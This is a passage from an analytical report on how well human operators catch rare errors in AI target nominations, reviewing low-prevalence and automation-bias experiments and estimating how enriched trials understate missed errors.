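About 20% of students who had not seen an earlier failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The number of consecutive correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Among students who had not seen a failure, fewer accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5, the opposite of what we would expect if they had learned that errors were rare. However, the groups were small, and 20 diagnoses may be too few to change anyone's expectations, since Wolfe and Van Wert estimated that people judge prevalence over about four dozen trials.

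Students who had seen the early failure also checked more thoroughly for the rest of the session, opening 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for those who hadn't. Their trust recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking stayed at the higher level. People can evidently regain trust in a machine and still keep checking it, so asking operators how much they trust it is a poor substitute for recording what they examine. The session lasted only about two hours, so it is unclear whether the habit would survive months of correct nominations.

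An earlier experiment suggests that the benefit depends on the kind of failure people have experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students on a version of the same simulation and analysed 23 of them. They warned every student that the aid could fail, but it failed during training for only half of them, giving no alarm for 2 of 10 faults. In the 100-minute test, the aid correctly detected and diagnosed 11 of 14 faults, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

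Among students who had only been warned, 80% missed the first fault that the aid overlooked, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such omissions in training. At the second omission, the rates were 22% and 18%, so one omission during the test had helped the warned group about as much as two in training had helped the other group. Each group had only about a dozen students, so the percentages are imprecise, but the first difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

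The training did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. About 74% accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, whether or not they had experienced omissions. Bahner and colleagues report that, in a previous study, people who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. Students seem to have learned which of the aid's functions was unreliable, rather than becoming more suspicious of the aid in general. In the 2019 naval experiment, by contrast, people paid equal attention to the three displays, perhaps because those displays did the same job and differed only in how well they did it. An operator who has learned that a classifier misses targets may be no better prepared to question the targets it nominates.

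In both life-support experiments, people could also find out that the machine had failed, because a wrong repair left the warning light on and an unnoticed fault pushed the cabin's readings out of range. A false nomination that an operator confirms may leave no such sign. The operator would then not know about the first error, so the second could be just as hard to catch.

### Rare targets with an automated aid

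None of these experiments varied the frequency of targets. Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett varied it in *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, using a task with an automated aid on the screen. Their 56 students saw a vertical bar representing an amount of raw material and had to accept short bars for production and reject long ones. Long bars made up 50% of the bars for some students and 10% for others. On half of the trials, a coloured cue showed the aid's recommendation, which was right 95% of the time. On some trials, a line also marked the halfway point between the average short bar and the average long bar. Students learned after every answer whether they had been right.

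Students who rarely saw long bars were much more reluctant to reject a bar. Their criterion averaged 0.57, compared with 0.02 in the other group, and the bias was about the same whatever help was on the screen. Together, the aid and the line raised sensitivity from 1.73 to 2.14. Based on these averages, the signal-detection formulas predict that students without any help would miss about 20% of long bars when they were common and 38% when they were rare. With both kinds of help, they would miss about 15% and 31%. By these estimates, the help reduced misses, but students were still about twice as likely to miss long bars when they were rare.

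This is the most direct evidence that learned rarity still biases people when they have a machine's advice. Its weakness is the timing of the cue, which appeared after a random delay averaging 0.68 seconds, while students in the low-prevalence group answered in 0.46 seconds on average. By that time, the cue would have appeared on only about half of the aided trials. The aid may have failed to reduce the bias partly because students often answered before they saw its recommendation.

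A recommendation to accept a bar corresponds to a nomination. These recommendations were wrong about 5% of the time when long bars were common and 0.6% of the time when they were rare. An error rate of 0.6% is in the range expected of a very reliable classifier, but a student in the low-prevalence group would have received only about four wrong recommendations to accept in 800 aided trials. Kneeland and colleagues based their measures on all the bars, so the experiment shows how rarity affected decisions about long bars in general, not how often students caught the aid's errors.

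### When most alarms are false

People make the opposite mistake with a machine that raises many false alarms. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 airport security screeners on a simulated X-ray task. An explosives detection system raised an alarm on suspicious bags, and the experimenters varied its reliability.

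One of their measures was positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, which equals one minus the error prevalence. Screeners acted on fewer alarms when this value was low. In the worst case, the system raised an alarm on 20% of harmless bags and only 30% of its alarms were correct. Screeners then ignored about half of the true alarms for explosives that were difficult to see. Human-factors researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. In targeting, it would produce false rejections. Maven's first users in Somalia may have experienced something similar when they gave up on algorithms that were picking up everything.

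Deference to the machine's advice cannot explain why screeners ignored true alarms, because deferring would have meant following them. Learned rarity can explain it, since correct alarms were now less common than false ones and screeners wanted more evidence before believing an alarm. A loss of trust in the machine can also explain it. The effect was strong for difficult targets, where the image gave screeners little evidence to correct a mistaken expectation.

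Hügli and colleagues recommend giving operators clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of the alarms are correct. They also argue that sensitivity and positive predictive value describe a detection system better than accuracy does. The same applies to a classifier that nominates targets, because its error prevalence depends on how common targets are. An operator using the same classifier could be too ready to confirm its nominations where targets are common and too ready to reject them where targets are scarce.

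## What helps people catch rare errors?

Some remedies make operators better at recognising false nominations, while others only make them more willing to reject nominations, including real targets. If 1% of 10,000 nominations are false, operators catch one more error for each percentage point increase in the catch rate, but wrongly reject 99 more real targets for each percentage point increase in the false rejection rate.

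Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of these attempts, then describes a method that worked.

### Delays, search maps and second observers

In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including a "speeding ticket" that warned volunteers when they answered "no target" too quickly. An early report on this work, *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* (Van Wert, Horowitz and colleagues, 2006), found that the warnings slowed these answers by about 0.7 seconds. But Peltier and Becker, in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (2017), report that accuracy, criterion and sensitivity did not change. They suggest that volunteers had already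 decided and were only waiting to press the key. A compulsory pause before confirming a nomination would probably lose few real targets, but it would also catch few errors unless the operator used the time, for example to open a second image.

Peltier and Becker tried showing people which parts of a picture they had not yet searched. Volunteers looked for the cartoon character Waldo in crowded drawings, or for a T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a target. Grey shading either lifted from an area when volunteers looked at it, covered an area once they looked away, or lifted automatically from one area after another.

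| Task and shading | Targets detected without shading | Targets detected with shading | False alarms without shading | False alarms with shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waldo, lifted by looking | 65% | 76% | 15% | 12% |
| Waldo, added after looking | 66% | 53% | 9% | 10% |
| Waldo, lifted automatically | 71% | 59% | 22% | 27% |
| Letters, added after looking | 35% | 32% | 2% | 3% |
| Letters, lifted by looking | 35% | 37% | 2% | 6% |

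Only the first version helped, and the same kind of shading made no reliable difference in the letter search. Shading that appeared after people had looked at an area may have hurt their search by discouraging them from returning when they had examined one figure and overlooked Waldo beside it.

A targeting display could likewise show which images and reports an operator has not opened. That might help people like the six students in the life-support experiment who accepted a wrong diagnosis without opening all the readings, but it would not help those who opened the readings and did not take them in.

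*Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* (Miyazaki, 2015) reports a test of whether filming people keeps their criterion from rising. According to Becker and colleagues, filming improved detection overall but did not reduce the low-prevalence effect. The improvement could still be useful to a commander, even if people continue to miss a larger share of rare errors than of common ones. If filming works by making people readier to report a target, as Miyazaki expected, it would also increase false rejections.

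The evidence on pairing observers is mixed. In a 2021 study, Melina Kunar and colleagues found that having two people search each display reduced misses of rare targets. Becker and colleagues count the pairing experiment in the 2007 series as a failure, while Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, count it as a success.

The effect of pairing operators would depend on how their answers are combined. The strict operator described earlier caught 50 of 100 false nominations and rejected about 225 of 9,900 correct ones. If two such operators made independent mistakes and either could reject a nomination, they would catch 75 false nominations and reject about 445 correct ones. If both had to agree before rejecting, they would catch only 25 false nominations. Real pairs would probably gain less from letting either operator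 reject, because the rarity of false nominations makes both reluctant to do so.

Majority voting can cause more rare cases to be missed. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed students' judgements of whether white blood cells were blasts, which the students had learned to treat as cancerous. When 10% of the cells were blasts, individual students missed 51% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If most people miss an error, adding voters makes it more likely that the majority will miss it.

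Pairing operators is practical but doubles the staff time. A command could reserve it for nominations where a mistake would do the most harm.

### A short burst of common targets

One method in the 2007 series did work. Wolfe and colleagues inserted a block of simulated bags, half of which held a weapon, into a long search in which weapons were rare. Volunteers received feedback after each bag in the block but not during the rest of the search. After the block, they found more of the rare weapons.

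Peltier and Becker point out that false alarms also rose while sensitivity did not, so the volunteers had become more willing to report a weapon but no better at recognising one. An operator could do a similar exercise partway through a shift, but it would lead to more false rejections and take some time away from real nominations.

The benefit of such retraining might not last. In the face-matching experiments by Papesh and colleagues, only one version helped, and its effect wore off before the end of the session.

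### Known errors scattered through the work

Becker and colleagues tested whether the extra targets could be spread through the search instead of grouped in a block. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among offset Ls. Each student did the search twice, once with 250 ordinary displays and once with 50 more displays added, in an order that varied between students. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays, and students got no feedback on them. About half of the students saw the added displays as a block in the middle of the search, and half of those displays contained a T. The other students saw the added displays at random points, and all 50 contained a T. After each added display, a message showed the correct answer for three seconds, and a red circle marked any T.

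Both methods raised detection of the Ts in the ordinary displays by about the same amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also took longer to decide that a display held no target, 2.99 seconds on average compared with 2.76.

The second experiment tested whether the benefit extends to targets unlike the inserted ones. Students searched for either a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of 150 ordinary displays. Becker and colleagues mixed in 50 extra displays and varied how many contained each letter. The table gives the average gain in detection for a letter, divided by the standard deviation of the individual gains.

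| Share of inserted displays containing the letter | Gain in detecting that letter |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

The insertions doubled the share of displays with any target, from 20% to 40%, but people got no better at finding a letter that the insertions never included. That letter's share of all displays fell slightly, from 10% to 7.5%.

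In the third experiment, an eye tracker recorded where 32 students looked. With insertions, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, mainly because students more often looked at the target. Misses in which they never looked at it fell from 17.8% to 12.5% of the displays with a target, while misses in which they looked at it without recognising it did not change reliably. Students also looked first at shapes resembling the letter most common in the insertions.

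The fourth experiment, with 81 students, tested whether feedback was necessary by giving it to only some of them. One letter made up 80% of the insertions and the other 20%. Across both groups, detection of the frequently inserted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. The gain did not differ reliably between students with and without feedback, so Becker and colleagues concluded that insertions work mainly by making a target seem more common.

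They still recommend feedback because it ensures that people notice the inserted targets they missed. Students who received feedback detected more targets overall, but that average includes the ordinary search, in which nobody received it. Feedback also seemed to help with the less common letter, but the gain was small and significant only on a one-sided test.

Airports already use a similar method. Many countries require threat image projection, in which software adds a fictional gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who detects the threat learns immediately that it was fictional. Airports use the system mainly to train and monitor screeners, and those whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

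Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not. Screeners also said the system made their work more engaging. However, the airports may have differed in other ways, and performance data from the system are classified.

Airports add fictional threats to only 1–4% of bags, whereas Becker and colleagues added one display for every three or five ordinary ones. A targeting cell that checked 70 nominations a day would have to insert 14 errors to match the lower of the rates Becker and colleagues used. It is unknown whether inserting one or two a day would help.

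Inserting known errors would give operators feedback that real work cannot provide. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking identity cards, points out that nobody would need a human screener if the right answers were already known. Inserted errors could also offset the one-sided feedback that operators are likely to receive, a problem Weatherford and colleagues describe in identity checks. A targeting system could store past false nominations, show them to operators among the real ones, and reveal the answer afterwards. It would have to remove each inserted nomination before a confirmation could reach a firing unit.

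The second experiment suggests that such a library would help only with the kinds of error it contains. Operators who often saw school buses labelled as troop carriers might get better at catching that error but not at catching cranes labelled as launchers. Errors that nobody has yet seen the classifier make are the hardest to prepare for. Becker and colleagues caution that they deliberately used letters that were as different as possible, and that varied examples from one category, such as weapons, might help with the whole category.

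The benefit of insertions could also be smaller for an operator who confirms a classifier's identifications than for someone who searches. In the eye-tracking experiment, insertions helped people look in the right place, which the classifier's box already does. They might still direct an operator's attention to a telling detail inside or beside the box. Otherwise, any gain would have to come from a lower criterion, as it did when Wolfe and colleagues used a short period in which weapons were common.

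A lower criterion would increase false rejections. In the earlier example, an operator who treated both errors as equally bad caught 28 of 100 false nominations at 1% error prevalence and rejected about 10 correct ones. Adding one known error for every five real nominations would raise the error prevalence the operator experiences to 17.5%. If the same operator adjusted fully to that frequency, they would catch 74 of the 100 real errors but reject about 300 correct nominations. False alarms hardly changed in the letter experiments because people seldom mistake an L for a T once they look at it.

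In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), inserted catch trials did not improve sensitivity over double screening. They might still help an operator who works alone.

Inserted errors also change the behaviour they are used to measure. If they make operators more alert, the share of inserted errors operators catch will overstate the share of real errors they would catch without the insertions.

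### Pressure, stakes and rewards

Telling people that they miss too many targets makes them report more targets. Kunar and colleagues asked untrained volunteers to search mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they themselves were missing about 40%, whatever their real score. This group missed 1.6 standard deviations fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but false alarms rose by 1.3 standard deviations. Sensitivity did not change. Telling people that they were doing better than average made no difference.

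In a second experiment, volunteers also read that they were making too many false alarms. Their misses did not fall reliably, and their false alarms still rose. The method suits operators poorly because it relies on deception and would stop working once they discovered it. A command could give honest scores instead, but only on nominations whose status it knows.

Kunar and colleagues also tried to increase motivation without deception. People who signed a pledge to search carefully missed fewer targets in a letter search but not in mammograms, perhaps because they already took the medical task seriously. In the last experiment, 20 volunteers read a passage stressing that missed cancers and wrong diagnoses harm patients, and 20 read a neutral one. Those who read about the harm missed fewer cancers, by 0.9 standard deviations, with no detectable rise in false alarms.

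That is the best trade-off among these experiments, but the groups were small. The measured criterion also became more lenient, so a larger study might find some extra false alarms. Operators could easily receive such a briefing before a shift, but those who already know that a mistake can kill civilians may gain less from it than students did.

Rewards can also help people catch rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) asked participants recruited online to search for several targets, some rarer than others. Participants found rare targets faster and missed fewer of them when the rarest earned the most points than when all targets earned the same. The reward reduced the low-prevalence effect but did not eliminate it. Earlier studies of reward had mixed results, though in one by Vidhya Navalpakkam and colleagues, a large enough reward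 restored detection of rare targets.

Rewarding operators for catching errors gives them more to lose by missing one, so it should also produce more false rejections. A command could recognise operators for the errors they catch, but it would first have to establish which rejected nominations were false, because rewarding every rejection would encourage operators to reject real targets.

### Asking a different question

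Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, had people pick the item in each display that most resembled the target, even if there was no target, instead of asking them whether one was present. Across three experiments with 125 adults in total, this sharply reduced the low-prevalence effect, and people often picked the target when there was one.

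The drawback is that people pick a harmless item whenever a display has no target. Gillies and Kosovicheva tried to solve this in 2025 by adding a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target. Becker and colleagues report that the low-prevalence effect returned in this yes-or-no decision.

The method doesn't transfer directly to an operator who judges one nomination at a time, because that operator already faces that yes-or-no decision. A targeting cell could instead show nominations in batches and ask which one looks least like a real target. At 1% error prevalence, about 18% of batches of 20 would contain a false nomination. If the first operator always picked it out, about 18% of the nominations passed to a second operator would be false, so errors would no longer be very rare. Nobody has tested this arrangement with machine nominations, and it would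 delay some strikes.

Epping and colleagues varied both the feedback and how participants answered in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether images of blood cells showed blasts, and received feedback on a third of the images. Blasts made up 20% of the images without feedback. Among the images with feedback, they made up 20% for some participants and 50% for others. Some participants answered yes or no, while others used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

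When 20% of the cells shown with feedback were blasts, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the images without feedback and mistook 10–15% of the other cells for blasts. Balanced feedback reduced misses and increased false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. By contrast, feedback in which targets are realistically rare tends to make people less willing to report a target. Caruso and colleagues found this in visual search, and *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* found it with similar cell images.

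The prizes may have contributed to the change along with the feedback. They depended only on the feedback images, so participants who saw balanced feedback also had a financial reason to adopt a more lenient criterion. Epping and colleagues recommend measuring performance on a separate set of images in which blasts appear at their real frequency.

Probability judgements made little difference to individual miss rates, but they improved the combined answers of nine people when feedback contained few blasts. Even then, the combined probabilities were too low. After Epping and colleagues had adjusted each person's answers, about 75% of the images that the group rated between 29% and 43% likely to be blasts really were blasts. They corrected the group's probability *p* to a new value *f* with

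ln[*f* / (1 − *f*)] = α ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] + β,

where β moves all the probabilities up or down and α makes them more or less extreme. They estimated both numbers from the feedback images, for which they knew the right answers. The corrected group probabilities missed only about 9% of blasts, with false alarms on about 3% of other cells. Adjusting individual answers without the group correction had the opposite effect, raising individual misses to nearly 60%.

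In these miss rates, an image counts as a blast only if its estimated probability of being one exceeds 50%, which is too high a cut-off when missed errors are especially harmful. If missing a false nomination is 99 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, an operator should reject whenever the chance that the nomination is false exceeds 1%. A slider would let a command choose that cut-off openly, although people may find it hard to distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance. Nine judgements per nomination would be too slow for most targeting work. A smaller group could review doubtful cases, but estimating the correction would still require known false nominations that resemble the classifier's real errors.

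## What error rates have targeting trials used, and how far can they mislead?

Since the 1980s, military researchers have tested how well people work with software that flags possible targets. Most of these tests were enriched trials, in which the software made mistakes much more often than a very reliable classifier would. If operators catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, enriched trials will overestimate the share they would catch in real use.

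### Published trials

US forces had no evidence that they destroyed any of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in the 1991 Gulf War. After the war, the US Air Force worked on software that marks likely launchers in radar images. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) reports an experiment in which 12 observers searched for a launcher in 180 images, once with the software's marks and once without. Every image contained one launcher and two support vehicles. The software put four boxes on each image, so at least three of them marked something other than the launcher.

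In *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008), students acted as a tank gunner while also operating a ground robot and answering spoken questions. Vibrating pads around the waist and a dot on the screen pointed towards possible enemies. In each 15-minute scenario, one version of this aid gave 10 correct alerts and 8 false ones, while the other gave 2 correct alerts and no false ones but missed 8 enemies.

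In a later experiment, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018, *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*) had people look for tanks in computer-generated grassland. The aid displayed a tank icon above each object it identified as a tank. For one group, its mistakes were icons above houses, and for the other, tanks without icons. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*) used sonar images of the seafloor, half of which contained a mine. The software drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine.

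Two other experiments tested aids for combat identification, the task of telling friends from enemies. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003), soldiers fired live rounds at pop-up targets with a simulated identification system on the rifle. Each scenario had ten enemy and five friendly targets. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2001), students were asked whether photographs of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier.

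The table gives the share of false marks or alerts where the published counts allow it. For the two combat identification experiments, it shows how often the aid was wrong in either direction.

| Experiment | Participants | Machine errors | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues, launchers in radar images | 12 observers | At least 75% of marks false | Marks raised confidence but not accuracy |
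| Dzindolet and colleagues, camouflaged soldiers | 91 students | Aid wrong about 10%, 25% or 40% of the time | People relied on the aid too much more often than too little |
| Kogler, live fire | 12 military police soldiers | Aid wrong 40% of the time or never | Reliability affected how many friendly targets soldiers shot at, but not how many enemies they missed |
| Chen and Terrence, tank gunnery | 24 students | 44% of alerts false, or none | False alerts did more harm to people with good attentional control, and missing alerts to the others |
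| Monfort and colleagues, tanks in grassland | 140 students and online workers | 0% to 75% of marks false in one group, none in the other | False marks did more harm than missing ones |
| Knocton and colleagues, sea mines | 70 people at a university | 13% or 21% of marks false | Once people had practised, they did no better with the aid than without it |

The lowest share of false marks that can be calculated for any trial condition is 13%, excluding conditions with no false marks. A classifier whose nominations are 99% correct would have a share of 1%. Each person in the mine experiment saw 102 marks, 18 of them false. At a share of 1%, about one would have been false.

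Only one of the six experiments is known to have used soldiers. Monfort and colleagues considered military experience unnecessary for such a simple visual task. Their view is reasonable for spotting a tank in a field, but less so for deciding whether a vehicle beside a school is a lawful target.

Bryant's *Combat Identification (15au)* (2009) summarises three further experiments, by Wang, Jamieson, Hollands and their colleagues, on another aid for riflemen. The aid sends out a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes back, the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. Participants had trouble estimating how reliable the aid was, but relied on it more appropriately when the experimenters told them its reliability.

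The researchers judged whether participants relied on the aid appropriately by comparing each person's criterion with the best one for that experiment's mix of friends and enemies and the weight given to each kind of error. Under the cost formula, the best criterion changes when friends or enemies become rarer. Someone who relied on an aid appropriately in an enriched trial could therefore rely on it too much or too little in the field without behaving any differently.

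In another experiment that Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a virtual village without machine advice. When their briefing mentioned a general threat, they mistook friendly or neutral people for enemies slightly more often, although the evidence was marginal. An operator who expects every nomination to be a real target might make the same kind of mistake.

### Why the machines were wrong so often

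Many of these researchers wanted to know how reliable an aid must be before it helps people find targets, so they had to test unreliable aids. Chen and Terrence cite a review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who found that aids less than about 70% reliable were worse than no aid.

Researchers also looked for the point where an aid stops being useful in earlier trials. In a 1986 study that See and colleagues describe, radar operators correctly designated targets 67% of the time without an aid, 93% with an aid that made no false marks, and 90% with one false mark per image. With three false marks per image, they did no better than without the aid. The researchers recommended that designers aim for no more than one false mark per image. If an image has a single target, that standard would still allow half of the marks to be wrong.

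Few of the trials measured how often people stopped the machine's mistakes, although stopping them is the confirming operator's job. Chen and Terrence counted how many enemies and civilians participants detected, but not how many false alerts they recognised.

The figures for civilians are still relevant, because an operator confirming a target must notice what is around it. The aid never pointed to civilians. Participants noticed an average of 36% of civilians with the version of the aid that gave false alerts and 49% with the version that missed enemies. The difference was reliable only among people who had rated their own attentional control highly.

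In the mine experiment, people who did not know the aid's false alarm rate reported mines more readily when that rate was higher. Knocton and colleagues calculated this bias from all the images, marked and unmarked. The aid marked 57 images in one block and 45 in the other, so anyone who simply followed it would have shown the same shift. The result therefore does not show whether people became better or worse at catching false marks.

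Monfort and colleagues report that people accepted more false marks as the aid became less reliable, which would be the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. But their measure, the share of clicks that landed on something other than a tank, rises with the number of marked houses even if the catch rate stays the same. Suppose people click on 95% of marked tanks and 5% of marked houses. About 1% of their clicks land on houses when 30 tanks and 6 houses are marked, compared with about 14% when 9 tanks and 27 houses are marked.

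Their other findings do not have this problem. People whose aid wrongly marked houses missed more tanks, even though the aid also marked every tank correctly, and they spent less time on each scene as false marks became more common. Some may have given up on a task the aid was making harder. An operator with a very reliable classifier would have little reason to give up, so an enriched trial can also create difficulties that would not arise in real use.

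*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports figures that give a catch rate directly, although the task was to monitor a gauge. Students heard an automated alert meant to signal that a reading had left its safe range, and learned after each trial whether they had responded correctly. For one group, 32 of the 72 alerts were false. This group accepted 35% of the false alerts and 93% of the correct ones, so its catch rate was 65% and its false rejection rate 7%.

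Dixon and colleagues deliberately made errors frequent. Earlier experiments had typically included only two or three errors of a given kind, and their statistical evidence was weak. Frequent errors made the catch rate easier to measure, but they may also have raised it.

As with a classifier's accuracy, an aid's reliability figure can make its false alerts seem rarer than they are. Both versions of the gunner's aid were 60% reliable, but 44% of one version's alerts were false and none of the other's. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested a baggage-screening aid that classified 90% of bags correctly at its best setting. Because only 30% of the bags contained a forbidden item, 21% of the aid's alerts were false. As recently as July 2026, then, researchers were publishing tests of people working with machines that make far more errors than a classifier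 whose nominations are 99% correct.

### How large the mistake could be

The table shows what would happen to 10,000 nominations if operators missed false nominations as often as volunteers in the 2005 experiment missed tools in cluttered displays. The volunteers searched without machine advice, so their miss rates are not estimates for operators.

| Error prevalence | False nominations | Share missed | Wrongly confirmed | Prediction from a trial at 50% |
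|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 7% | 350 | 350 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 16% | 160 | 70 |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 | 7 |

In a trial where 50% of nominations were false, operators would miss 7% of the false ones. If evaluators assumed the same miss rate when only 1% of nominations were false, they would predict that operators would wrongly confirm 0.07% of all nominations. The real figure would be 0.30%, more than four times as high. A trial with 10% false nominations would lead them to predict 0.16%, about half the real figure.

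The gap could be wider for an even more accurate classifier. If the share of false nominations that operators miss rose by another 14 percentage points as the error rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, as it did between 10% and 1%, they would miss 44%. Among 100,000 nominations, 100 of them false, they would wrongly confirm 44, compared with the 7 expected from the trial with a 50% error rate. This assumes that the logarithmic pattern from the airport-scanning game continues, which no experiment with operators has tested.

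The size of the understatement depends only on the two miss rates:

real number wrongly confirmed / predicted number = share missed in real use / share missed in the trial.

If operators missed 7% of false nominations in a trial, the real number of misses can be at most about 14 times the predicted number, because operators cannot miss more than all of them. For the students monitoring the gauge, who missed 35%, the limit is just under 3 times. A higher catch rate in the trial therefore allows a larger underestimate.

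Other experiments suggest smaller factors than the tool-search experiment did. The next table gives the same calculation for the road-hazard and mammography studies.

| Task | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, 50% and 1% | 7% | 30% | 4.3 |
| Mammograms, 50% and about 1% | 12% | 30% | 2.5 |
| Road hazards with feedback, 50% and 4% | 18.2% | 39.7% | 2.2 |
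| Road hazards without feedback, 50% and 4% | 23.6% | 26.6% | 1.1 |

The mammography figures come closest to comparing an enriched trial with real work, although the two settings differed in more than prevalence. The last row is relevant to targeting because operators seldom learn whether a nomination was false. If they behaved like the drivers without feedback, an enriched trial would mislead evaluators only slightly.

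A rough calculation for the gauge task gives a factor within this range. The students' average rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 1.9 and a criterion of about 0.5. If rarer false alerts raised their criterion by 0.75, as much as the drivers' criterion rose when they had feedback, the students would catch about 36% of false alerts instead of 65%. They would miss 1.8 times as many as predicted from the trial. This calculation assumes the size of the shift and leaves out any loss of attention that a more reliable machine might cause.

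An enriched trial can also exaggerate how many real targets operators would reject. Suppose operators behaved like the drivers with feedback and checked 10,000 nominations, 4% of them false. A trial at 50% error prevalence would predict that they reject 826 real targets and miss 73 false nominations, when they would actually reject 134 and miss 159. A commander who relied on that trial would think the human check was safer than it is and that it rejected about six times as many real targets as it does.

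### What a better classifier gains

Improving the classifier would still reduce the number of wrongly confirmed nominations, but by a smaller proportion than it reduces the classifier's errors. Based on the figures for tools, cutting error prevalence from 10% to 1% reduces the share of nominations that operators wrongly confirm from 1.6% to 0.3%. The machine's errors fall to a tenth of their previous number, but the errors that get past the operator fall only to about a fifth. Cutting prevalence from 50% to 1% reduces the machine's errors fiftyfold and the wrongly confirmed ones about twelvefold.

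The small flight-simulation study by Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey offers tentative evidence of the same pattern for omissions. The best alarm missed 80% fewer abnormal readings than the worst one, but the reduction was only about 60% for the alarm and the person together.

Based on the figures for tools, cutting false nominations from 10% to 1% of the total could not increase the overall share of nominations that operators wrongly confirm. Operators wrongly confirmed 1.6% of all nominations when 10% were false. If 1% were false, they would wrongly confirm only 1% of all nominations even if they missed every false one.

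That holds for a fixed number of nominations, but a command that trusts its classifier more may also process more nominations. At 1,000 nominations a day and an error prevalence of 10%, operators who missed 16% of the errors would wrongly confirm 16 nominations a day. If the error prevalence fell to 1% while the workload grew to 10,000, and the operators now missed 30% of the errors, they would wrongly confirm 30 a day. Planners who assumed the catch rate would stay the same would still expect 16.

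## How can a trial keep errors rare and still measure the catch rate?

An evaluator can measure how many false nominations operators miss at an error prevalence of 1% by running a trial at 1%, but this takes a lot of work because operators have to check 99 correct nominations for every false one.

### The cost of rare errors

Suppose that operators miss about 30% of false nominations, as volunteers searching for tools did at 1% prevalence. To estimate a miss rate *m* to within a margin *w* with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

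*n* = 1.96² × *m*(1 − *m*) / *w*²

false nominations. For a miss rate of 30% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that comes to 81.

Another evaluator may only want to show that operators miss fewer than 5% of false nominations. Operators who missed 5% would catch 59 in a row only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹), so 59 catches with no misses are enough to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. The table gives the work involved if each nomination takes 20 seconds, the time B. described for Lavender.

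| Error prevalence | Nominations needed for 81 errors | Operator-hours | Nominations needed for 59 errors | Operator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 162 | 0.9 | 118 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 810 | 4.5 | 590 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 8,100 | 45 | 5,900 | 33 |
| 0.1% | 81,000 | 450 | 59,000 | 328 |

Halving the margin to 5 points would take four times as many nominations. Even a good group of operators, one that missed only 2% of errors, would fail the test with 59 errors about 70% of the time. Allowing one miss would raise the number of errors needed to 93.

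All these numbers assume that each false nomination provides independent evidence, which is not true of several judgements by the same operator. Suppose that half of all operators miss 10% of false nominations and the other half miss 50%, for an average of 30%. A trial with four operators could easily include three of the weaker kind, and giving the same four people more errors to check would not correct the imbalance. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of errors by

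1 + (*k* − 1)ρ,

where *k* is the number of errors each operator sees and ρ is the correlation between results from the same operator, 0.19 in this example. If four operators judge 20 false nominations each, their 80 results are worth only about 17 independent ones. The margin grows from 10 points to about 22.

Real specialists' catch rates also vary widely. In *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies* (Gallas, Chen and colleagues, 2019), individual radiologists detected between 40% and 100% of the cancers on the mammograms they read. Chance explains part of that range, because each radiologist saw fewer than 30 cancers per study on average.

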